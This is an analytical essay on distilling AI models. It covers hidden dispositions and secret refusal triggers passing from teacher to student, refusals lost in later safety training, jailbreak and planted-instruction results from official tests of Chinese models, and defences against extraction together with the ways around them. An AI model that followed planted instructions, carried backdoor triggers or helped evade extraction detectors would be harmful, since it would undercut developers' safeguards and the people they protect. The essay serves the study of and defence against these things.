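Refusal tests showed no consistent difference between the students, so they would not have revealed the change. About 2 percent of the words and symbols in the answers carried part of the disposition, at points where the two teachers would have continued differently. Many were ordinary words such as "hold" and "outcome". When Tang and Yen left these positions out of the training, the gap between the two Granite students fell from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points, and the gap between the Qwen students fell from 27.7 to 19.6. Having another model rewrite all the answers did not remove the disposition.

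Safety training afterwards did not solve the problem either. Training on pairs of better and worse answers made the students more careful, but the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm in only 39 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for a student of the unmodified teacher. Training to imitate safe answers made the student of the unmodified teacher less safe. It avoided harm in 3 percent of cases, down from 46, and answered 60 percent of the harmful requests on HarmBench, up from 21. This resembles what happened to the models trained on o1-mini's refusals, and is another reason to retest a model after any attempt to make it safer.

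Behavior that appears only in special circumstances is harder to pass on. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse every request that contained a secret trigger, such as a particular combination of common words, and to behave normally otherwise. The teachers refused 99 or 100 percent of requests with the trigger. Students that learned from the teachers' written answers or number sequences refused 0 to 3 percent, about the same as before.

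Students that also trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token did learn to refuse triggered requests. When trained on ordinary instructions, they refused between 19 and 85.5 percent of these requests, though no example had paired the complete trigger with a refusal. The probabilities presumably showed that the teacher was slightly more likely to refuse when some of the trigger words appeared.

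Mansurov and colleagues tested whether knowledge of particular exams passes from teacher models to students trained on their output. They trained teachers on exam questions, and students that saw only the teachers' answers to unrelated instructions improved by an average of 4.8 points on GPQA, a science test. Students that saw only number sequences improved by 3.2 points. The second result is weaker evidence because, in the one model they checked, numbers from a teacher that had never seen the exam produced more than half of the gain. The evidence was clearer on another exam, ARC-Challenge, where the same small model gained 6.3 points with the exam-trained teacher's numbers and lost 2.6 points with the other teacher's.

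These experiments suggest that a trait hidden in meaningless data passes only to a student that started from the same weights as its teacher, because the data have their effect only through those shared weights. Tang and Yen's science answers were meaningful text, from which any model can learn habits of reasoning and wording, whatever weights it started from. A Chinese laboratory that distills Claude starts from its own model, which is therefore unlikely to pick up Claude's traits from meaningless data but could pick them up from meaningful text.

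Adapted open models often share a base model, because most new adaptations start from Qwen. A developer who trains one adapted Qwen model on the answers of another may therefore transfer faults that neither model's developer knows about, and checking the answers for harmful content would not reveal them.

### Official tests of Chinese models

Government testers have examined several models from companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. In September 2025, CAISI reported that R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. When the models worked as agents with access to tools such as email, R1-0528 was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in what it read.

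These figures fit the idea that distillation strips out safeguards, but they don't test it. The testers ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. They could reach GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 only through services that may have had their own filters. Filters probably don't explain the whole difference, since the American group also included gpt-oss, an open-weight model. A more basic problem is that nobody has a version of R1 made without distillation to compare it with, so the difference may instead be due to DeepSeek putting less work into refusals.

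The July 2026 assessment of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 is evidence that distillation does not by itself ruin a model's refusals. Z.AI is among the companies accused of distilling Claude, yet GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used public jailbreaks. None of 31 published attacks hijacked it when it worked as an agent, and CAISI judged it potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. But GLM-5.2 never refused to develop working exploits for known software flaws when the task did not sound malicious, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

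CAISI discloses that for its safeguard tests it left the American models' external safeguards on, as the public encounters them, and added none to the Chinese models, as someone who downloads the weights would run them. The comparison shows which model is easier to misuse, but not how well each developer trained its model to refuse, because the American scores measure the model and its filters together.

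*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network. But K3 was much less capable than the best American models. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. It never gained full control of the target program in any of the 41 exploit tasks, whereas the best American models did so in about 20.

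The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about offensive hacking, so a data set built from Claude's answers would contain little on the subject. If so, the filters limited what the copy could do even though no copier obtained them. This is plausible, but Moonshot may also have chosen to train K3 on other skills, and K3 still beat GLM-5.2 on both tests. A copy that lacks a dangerous skill may also still be willing to try it, as K3 was when it attempted the attacks it was bad at.

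Two tests of the same model can measure different things. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter active, and on another company's servers without the filter. A refusal on Moonshot's service may come from the filter, so it is weak evidence of how the downloaded weights will behave. K3 also used its reasoning mode only in the first set-up, which makes the results even harder to compare.

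Other official reports leave out safeguards. CAISI (2026) published results on DeepSeek V4 Pro's capability and cost but none on its refusals. Its report on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, covers censorship instead. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Moonshot's model is unlikely to have got this behavior from Claude. A developer that takes capabilities or behavior from another company's model can still train its own model to behave as the developer or its government wants, including in what it refuses.

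### Limits built into a military system

No published experiment has tested whether a model's safety limits survive when an enemy army copies it. The conclusions below are inferred from chatbots, which differ in important ways from the models in weapons. A program that finds trucks in pictures, for instance, has no refusals that copying could remove.

Many of a weapon's limits, such as the requirement for an operator's approval or the boundary of the permitted area, are probably set by the surrounding software or the crew's procedures. An army that recovered only the model's weights would have to write its own rules, which might be stricter or looser.

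A limit can also be part of the model. Suppose a developer trains a recognition model to label ambulances so that a drone can avoid them. A captor who runs the weights unchanged keeps this ability if the captor's software acts on the label. But if the captor retrains the model on footage of tanks and trucks without ambulances, it may get worse at telling an ambulance from a truck, much as chat models lost refusals while learning harmless tasks. This could happen without anyone intending it, and testing how well the model finds tanks would not reveal it.

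Someone who copies a system by watching or querying it would get even less of its safety behavior. Most of the behavior an enemy can record is attacks, and when a drone does not attack, it is hard to tell why. Rare limits would be the hardest to copy, for the same reason that Mansurov's students did not learn the secret trigger from text. If a weapon stops attacking only when it detects a surrender signal, and no recording contains one, a copy trained on those recordings cannot learn the rule.

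Language models that help staff officers are closer to the models in the experiments. If an army trains a small model on a larger one's answers so that the small model can run on a closed network, it may also copy the larger model's tendency to accept harm. ManagerBench covers civilian operations, but commanders face similar choices between an objective and a risk to people. Tang and Yen's results suggest that the army should test how its model makes these choices, as well as which requests it refuses.

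White leaves open whether the law treats a retrained model as a new weapon. If it does, the reviewers would have to work out which limits the original had before they could check whether the copy still had them.

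## Making deployed systems harder to copy

A distiller can train only on the answers a company sells, just as an air force can record only the signals a radar crew transmits, so the simplest defense is to reveal less. Companies can also watch for suspicious customers, make answers less useful for training, or mark answers so they can recognize a model trained on them. These measures complement hardware that protects the weights stored on a device and laws that punish copying.

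### Wartime reserve modes

A military aircraft identifies enemy radars by comparing the signals it receives with a file of known ones. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US Air Force gathers intelligence on foreign radars and jammers and uses it to reprogram its own equipment. An army can disrupt this process by giving a radar a wartime reserve mode, which it never transmits in peacetime, such as a spare set of frequencies or a different pulse pattern. When the crew first uses this mode in a war, the signal matches nothing in the enemy's files.

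A new radar signal surprises the enemy only until they have recorded it and updated their aircraft. According to the defense company Terma, older radars could transmit only in the ways their hardware allowed, so analysts who had identified the reserve modes could develop countermeasures with confidence. Newer equipment can change its signals much more easily. Vedula and colleagues write that the Air Force could once spend months on a major software update without harming operations, but they conclude that its systems now need to adapt within seconds to minutes.

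An army could treat a drone's recognition model in the same way, by flying with an older model in peacetime and keeping a better one at its bases until it was needed. It couldn't store both on the drone in peacetime, because anyone who captured the drone might recover both. The army would also have little experience of using the better model. James Holmes, a naval strategist, points out in *Article Review 145* (2020) that a weapon is likely to underperform if its users never practice with it in realistic conditions. This is a serious problem for a recognition model, which may fail in smoke or dust if its developers never tested it in those conditions.

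### Conceal or reveal

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, published in *International Security*, Green and Long describe a wider trade-off. A state that reveals a military capability may deter an enemy, but the enemy can also prepare a countermeasure. Hiding the capability preserves its effect in war but deters nobody. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it with another and when they doubt that the adversary can respond.

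Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, give several Cold War examples:

| American capability | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking Soviet missile submarines, 1960s | Hide it | The Soviet Union could make its submarines quieter. A spy ring later revealed the tracking, and the United States took years to recover part of the ability |
| CANOPY WING, an alleged program to disrupt Soviet military command, early 1980s | Hide it | The Soviet Union could probably fix the weaknesses fairly easily |
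| Listening to Soviet air defense radio, 1983 | Show it, to expose Soviet lies about shooting down a Korean airliner | The ability was not unique, and Soviet air defense forces would be slow to change their procedures |
| Stealth aircraft, 1980s | Show that they worked but mislead the Soviet Union about how | The threat could deter without helping Soviet engineers to counter it |

The stealth case suggests a way to get some of the benefits of both revealing a weapon and concealing it. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth, although Soviet officials knew that the technology existed. That doesn't prove the deception worked, since stealth was hard to counter anyway. Part of the evidence for the campaign also comes from one of the people who ran it. Holmes suggests a similar approach that requires no lies, in which a state demonstrates what a weapon does but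 keeps its technical details secret. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses the B-1, F-117 and B-2 aircraft as examples of different ways to do this.

Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organizations so they could secure their software. Outsiders learned that the model existed and roughly what it could do, but could not collect its answers. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's stated reason for these precautions was to prevent misuse, especially hacking, rather than to prevent copying.

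Safeguards can make copying harder. A rival has to query a model to distill it, and if it asks Fable 5 about a restricted subject, it may get only a weaker model's answers. Z.AI reportedly gave up on distilling Fable 5 because of its safeguards. But safeguards that cover only a few subjects don't stop rivals from copying what the model can do in others.

Companies reveal their capabilities for different reasons than states do, mostly to attract customers and investors, and they earn little from a model they withhold. Under Green and Long's two conditions, a company has most reason to conceal a model when no competitor has a similar one and rivals could copy it quickly. Once a competitor sells something as good, withholding the model costs the company just as much and protects very little. Rivals learn what is possible even from an announcement. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological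 Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) discusses the spread of technology in an exchange about Green and Long's article.

### Detecting extraction in traffic

A company that sells access to a model can look for customers whose questions seem designed to copy it. A single question is rarely enough to identify them, because someone copying the model may ask for the same proof or computer program as a student. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) therefore examines 1,500 questions at a time.

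Their software turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings have similar lists. It then compares the new questions with a sample of past ordinary ones, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

*A* is the average similarity between two of the new questions, *B* the average similarity between two of the ordinary ones, and *C* the average similarity between a new question and an ordinary one. If all three are 0.5, the result is zero and the two sets look alike. If only *C* drops, to 0.3, the result is 0.4. Liu, Guo and Dong set the threshold for suspicion without using any examples of extraction. They compared samples of ordinary traffic with one another and chose the level that only 5 percent of those comparisons exceeded.

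The detector caught every set of questions in which at least a quarter came from an extractor. It caught 93.7 percent of sets when that share was 10 percent, and 59 percent when it was 5 percent. It wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of ordinary sets.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.3 percent can affect many honest customers. Suppose a company has a million business accounts that each send 1,500 questions a month, and a thousand of them belong to distillers who do nothing else:

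| Accounts | Number | Chance of a flag | Flagged in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 999,000 | 0.3% | 2,997 |
| Distillers | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

Three quarters of the flagged accounts are honest. If the errors are independent from month to month, about 35,000 honest accounts will receive at least one flag in a year. The company can't reasonably close an account because of a flag alone, but it can use the flags to decide which accounts to investigate.

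The true rate could also be much higher. In the tests, the ordinary questions for each comparison mostly came from a single task, such as judging film reviews. A chatbot's customers are far more varied, and a law firm that asks only about contracts could look very different from the average. The detector also relies on clean records of past traffic. When Liu, Guo and Dong replaced 5 percent of the reference questions with questions from an extractor, the false-positive rate rose to 62.7 percent. American companies may well have extractors' questions in their records, given how long the distillation campaigns have run.

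Distillers can also spread their questions over many accounts. In the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, less than half of one set. A company could examine shorter sets and still detect accounts used only for extraction. But with 100 questions in a set, the detector caught only 4.8 percent of the sets in which a tenth of the questions came from an extractor.

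Other evidence can help connect the accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. They also want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see, because the campaigns use several routes and switch automatically to another when a company blocks one.

A distiller can draw less suspicion by asking more ordinary questions, but these may be less useful. In one test, this tactic lowered the detection rate for sets with 5 percent extraction questions from 84 to 70 percent, but it also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76.4 to 67.4 percent. That loss of accuracy helps the defender, although the test covered only one simple task, and a more capable attacker might find questions that are both ordinary and useful.

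### Hiding reasoning and altering answers

Hiding a model's reasoning trace, as many companies do, leaves a student model with fewer worked steps to imitate. It also prevents honest customers from checking where the reasoning went wrong. The protection is incomplete because a customer can ask for an explanation, and a good explanation of a mathematics problem contains most of the steps. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that hidden reasoning has also leaked through a flaw in a commercial product.

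A company can also alter the answers themselves. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next word. One method, antidistillation sampling (ADS), uses another model to estimate which choices would most harm a student model trained on them, and favors those. The drawback is that customers receive the altered answers too.

In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) compared several defenses against copying. One defense, which alters a model's outputs, reduced accuracy for ordinary users by 2.1 percent and lowered the copy's average agreement with the original from 44.0 to 42.6 percent. On one set of financial questions, though, agreement rose from 28.4 to 33.7 percent, so altered outputs can occasionally help a copier.

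The American agencies recommend subtly altering answers only for suspected distillers. This spares most customers, but in the example above nearly 3,000 honest accounts a month could receive worse answers without knowing it. Distillers might notice first because, according to the agencies, they check the quality of answers to detect countermeasures. An honest customer has no such checks and may use a slightly worse contract or computer program. Asking suspected distillers to prove their identity would do less harm.

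Diao and colleagues propose a method that leaves each account's answers statistically unchanged. A model uses random numbers to choose among possible words, normally with new numbers for each request. Under their method, the numbers depend on the subject of the question and on how many questions about that subject the account has already asked. A single customer notices no difference, because the numbers still change from one question to the next. But if fifty accounts each ask their first question about quadratic equations, the model uses the same random numbers for all of them, so the answers are more alike than usual.

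The effect is easiest to see with a program that generates random pictures without a prompt. If *K* accounts each collect *T* pictures, the distiller normally has *KT* independent examples. With shared random numbers, every account receives the same *T* pictures. A standard bound on the difference between a student model's error in training and its error on new examples is then proportional to 1/√*T* instead of 1/√(*KT*). With fifty accounts, the bound is about seven times as large (√50).

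The loss is smaller with real questions. Diao and colleagues had a large Qwen model answer ten versions of each training question, then trained smaller models on the answers. GSM8K and MATH are mathematics tests, and HumanEval is a programming test.

| Student and test | Before training | Trained on normal answers | Trained on answers with shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
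| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The students still kept between 56 and 81 percent of the improvement. The experiment also favored the defense, because ten versions of one question share random numbers. A distiller would lose less by asking more varied questions, or by sorting the questions by subject and sending each subject through a single account, though an account used for only one subject might be easier to detect.

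The method has a drawback for honest users who work through many accounts. Diao and colleagues note that large academic evaluations would get less varied answers, and suggest giving them separate access. Large companies whose employees have individual accounts might notice the same effect.

### Planted knowledge

Some extraction programs base each question on names and terms in the previous answer. Dai and Dong try to lead such programs into a large collection of true but useless facts. For a medical model, they chose subjects such as humoral pathology, the old theory that diseases come from an imbalance of bodily fluids. They filtered the facts so that training on them would not improve a copy's medical test scores.

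The system scores each question for signs of extraction, such as length, words like "define" and "explain", and continued use in the same session. Once a score passes the threshold, the system adds a sentence to the normal answer that mentions one of the planted subjects. If the extraction program asks about that subject, the reply points to three more. The program can then use the rest of its budget asking about obsolete medicine. In one test with 200 questions, about 90 percent of the questions the program asked after detection were about planted subjects.

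Dai and Dong trained a small Llama model to copy GPT-4.1, using 500 of GPT-4.1's answers in each test. Across five sets of medical, financial and legal questions, the planted facts reduced the copy's average agreement with GPT-4.1 from 44.0 to 37.8 percent. The reduction was larger in medicine, from 62.3 to 54.1 percent on one test, and smaller in finance.

The defense's effectiveness depends heavily on how the copier works. It had almost no effect on programs that chose their questions in advance, because they never follow the planted links. Splitting the 500 questions among 20 sessions also reduced the effect on medical questions from 8.2 percentage points to 1.1, because the system judges each session separately. A distiller with thousands of accounts already splits its questions similarly.

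In tests, the system flagged none of 8,242 ordinary questions and did not reduce honest users' accuracy. But heavy honest use can score close to the threshold of 0.6. Dai and Dong report that 95 percent of scores for such use were at or below 0.57. A medical student who asked for many definitions might therefore get some unwanted history in the answers. The history is accurate, but a patient could mistake an obsolete theory for current advice.

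### Watermarks that persist in a copy

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a company hides in its model's text. For example, a secret key might select a quarter of the vocabulary at each step, and the model then chooses words from that quarter slightly more often than usual. Someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting those words. A rival's model trained on enough watermarked text may learn the same preference, so the company can test for it. Diao and colleagues note that earlier researchers found such traces even when only a small part of the rival model's training data was watermarked.

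For example, about 250 of 1,000 words in unmarked text should belong to the selected quarter. The standard deviation, a measure of how much this number varies by chance, is

√(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 13.7

If a suspect model uses 300 such words, the excess is 3.65 standard deviations. If the words are independent, an excess this large would occur by chance less than once in 7,000 tries. A company with enough text can therefore detect a preference too slight for a reader to notice.

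A watermark could provide evidence for a lawsuit or for sanctions, though it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. Most watermarks alter the model's choice of words. One watermark in Dai and Dong's comparison reduced the model's accuracy for ordinary users by 4.8 percent, more than any other defense they tested. A copier can try to remove the watermark by having another model reword the answers, but the rewording may damage the training data.

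### A benchmark across several attacks

Researchers often test a defense against only one way of copying a model. Liu and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark compares six extraction methods and also tests ten defenses. The defense tests used Qwen2.5-72B as the original and a model about a tenth of its size as the copy. Each attacker could ask the original 1,000 questions.

They ran the defenses against three of the six copying methods. One trains the copy on the original's answers to a fixed list of questions. QEDKS generates its questions from templates and from earlier answers. SODA also uses a fixed list, but trains the copy to prefer the original's answers to its own. The table shows how many percentage points three defenses that alter answers changed the copy's average accuracy on six tests. DOGe trains part of the original model to give answers that are less useful for training a copy,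 and Trace Rewriting has a model reword each complete answer for the same purpose.

| Defense | Fixed list | QEDKS | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| DOGe | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Trace Rewriting | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Only ADS against QEDKS made much difference. Trace Rewriting reduced accuracy every time, but by less than one point. Its results are also poor evidence of the value of hiding reasoning traces, because Qwen2.5-72B does not produce the long traces of a reasoning model.

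The effects may be small partly because the copies learned little. In a separate test without defenses, Llama copies trained on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 answers to fixed questions scored 60.7, 61.1 and 60.5 percent, which suggests that a defense had little improvement to prevent. The student models in Diao and colleagues' experiment learned much more, so those results are a better guide to how much a defense can reduce what a copy learns.

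MMD and another detector, SEAT, both flagged all 20 batches of QEDKS questions, but from the fixed list MMD flagged none and SEAT flagged one. Most questions on the fixed list came from real conversations with chatbots, which explains why they looked ordinary. An older detector, PRADA, missed every QEDKS batch and wrongly flagged one of the four batches of ordinary questions. Four batches are too few to measure false positives, since a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of ordinary batches would still flag none of the four about a third of the time.

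None of the three watermarks left a reliable trace in the copies. One test gave nearly the same result for the QEDKS copy as for a copy trained on unmarked answers, even though chance should produce the QEDKS result only about once in 40 million tries. Without that comparison, a company could have presented the QEDKS result in court as proof that its watermark had survived. Watermarks may persist better in a model trained on millions of marked answers, which this benchmark did not test.

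Liu and colleagues also tested rewording the marked answers before training copies on them. Translating the answers into French and back lowered the copies' accuracy by 5 to 11 points, while paraphrasing lowered it by less than 4. A copier worried about a watermark can therefore try to remove it with a fairly small loss of accuracy.

The last defense, DuFFin, tries to identify copies by comparing a model's answers to 508 multiple-choice questions with the original's. It ranked copies above other models less often than chance. The highest-scoring model was Qwen's own small chat model, which comes from the same developer as the original but was not one of the copies.

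### The patient buyer

No defense in the benchmark stopped a copier who asked ordinary questions and trained on the answers. An answer that helps a customer write a program can also be used to train a student model to write one. Making the answer useless for training would probably make it less useful to the customer. The company has to identify the copier instead, but a patient copier can behave like a customer, asking a normal number of questions on normal subjects from accounts with no visible connection. The copier can also buy transcripts from real customers, as SenseTime reportedly did through data vendors.

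Copying a model slowly enough to avoid notice takes time, and a rival usually wants to catch up before the model is out of date. A rival that wanted 800,000 answers, about as many as DeepSeek used to train its small models, and limited each account to an inconspicuous 20 questions a day would need 40 days with 1,000 accounts. If the company found and closed all but 50 of them, the rival would need more than two years, and the model would be obsolete long before then.

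If better safeguards contributed to the delay of Z.AI's next model, that suggests they can slow a rival down. When copying is harder, a rival must also spend more on its own experts, experiments and chips, so it loses some of the savings that made copying attractive.

Narrow skills are harder to protect. Ten accounts asking 20 questions a day could collect 5,000 answers in 25 days, about as many as the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers selected from o1 for their project.
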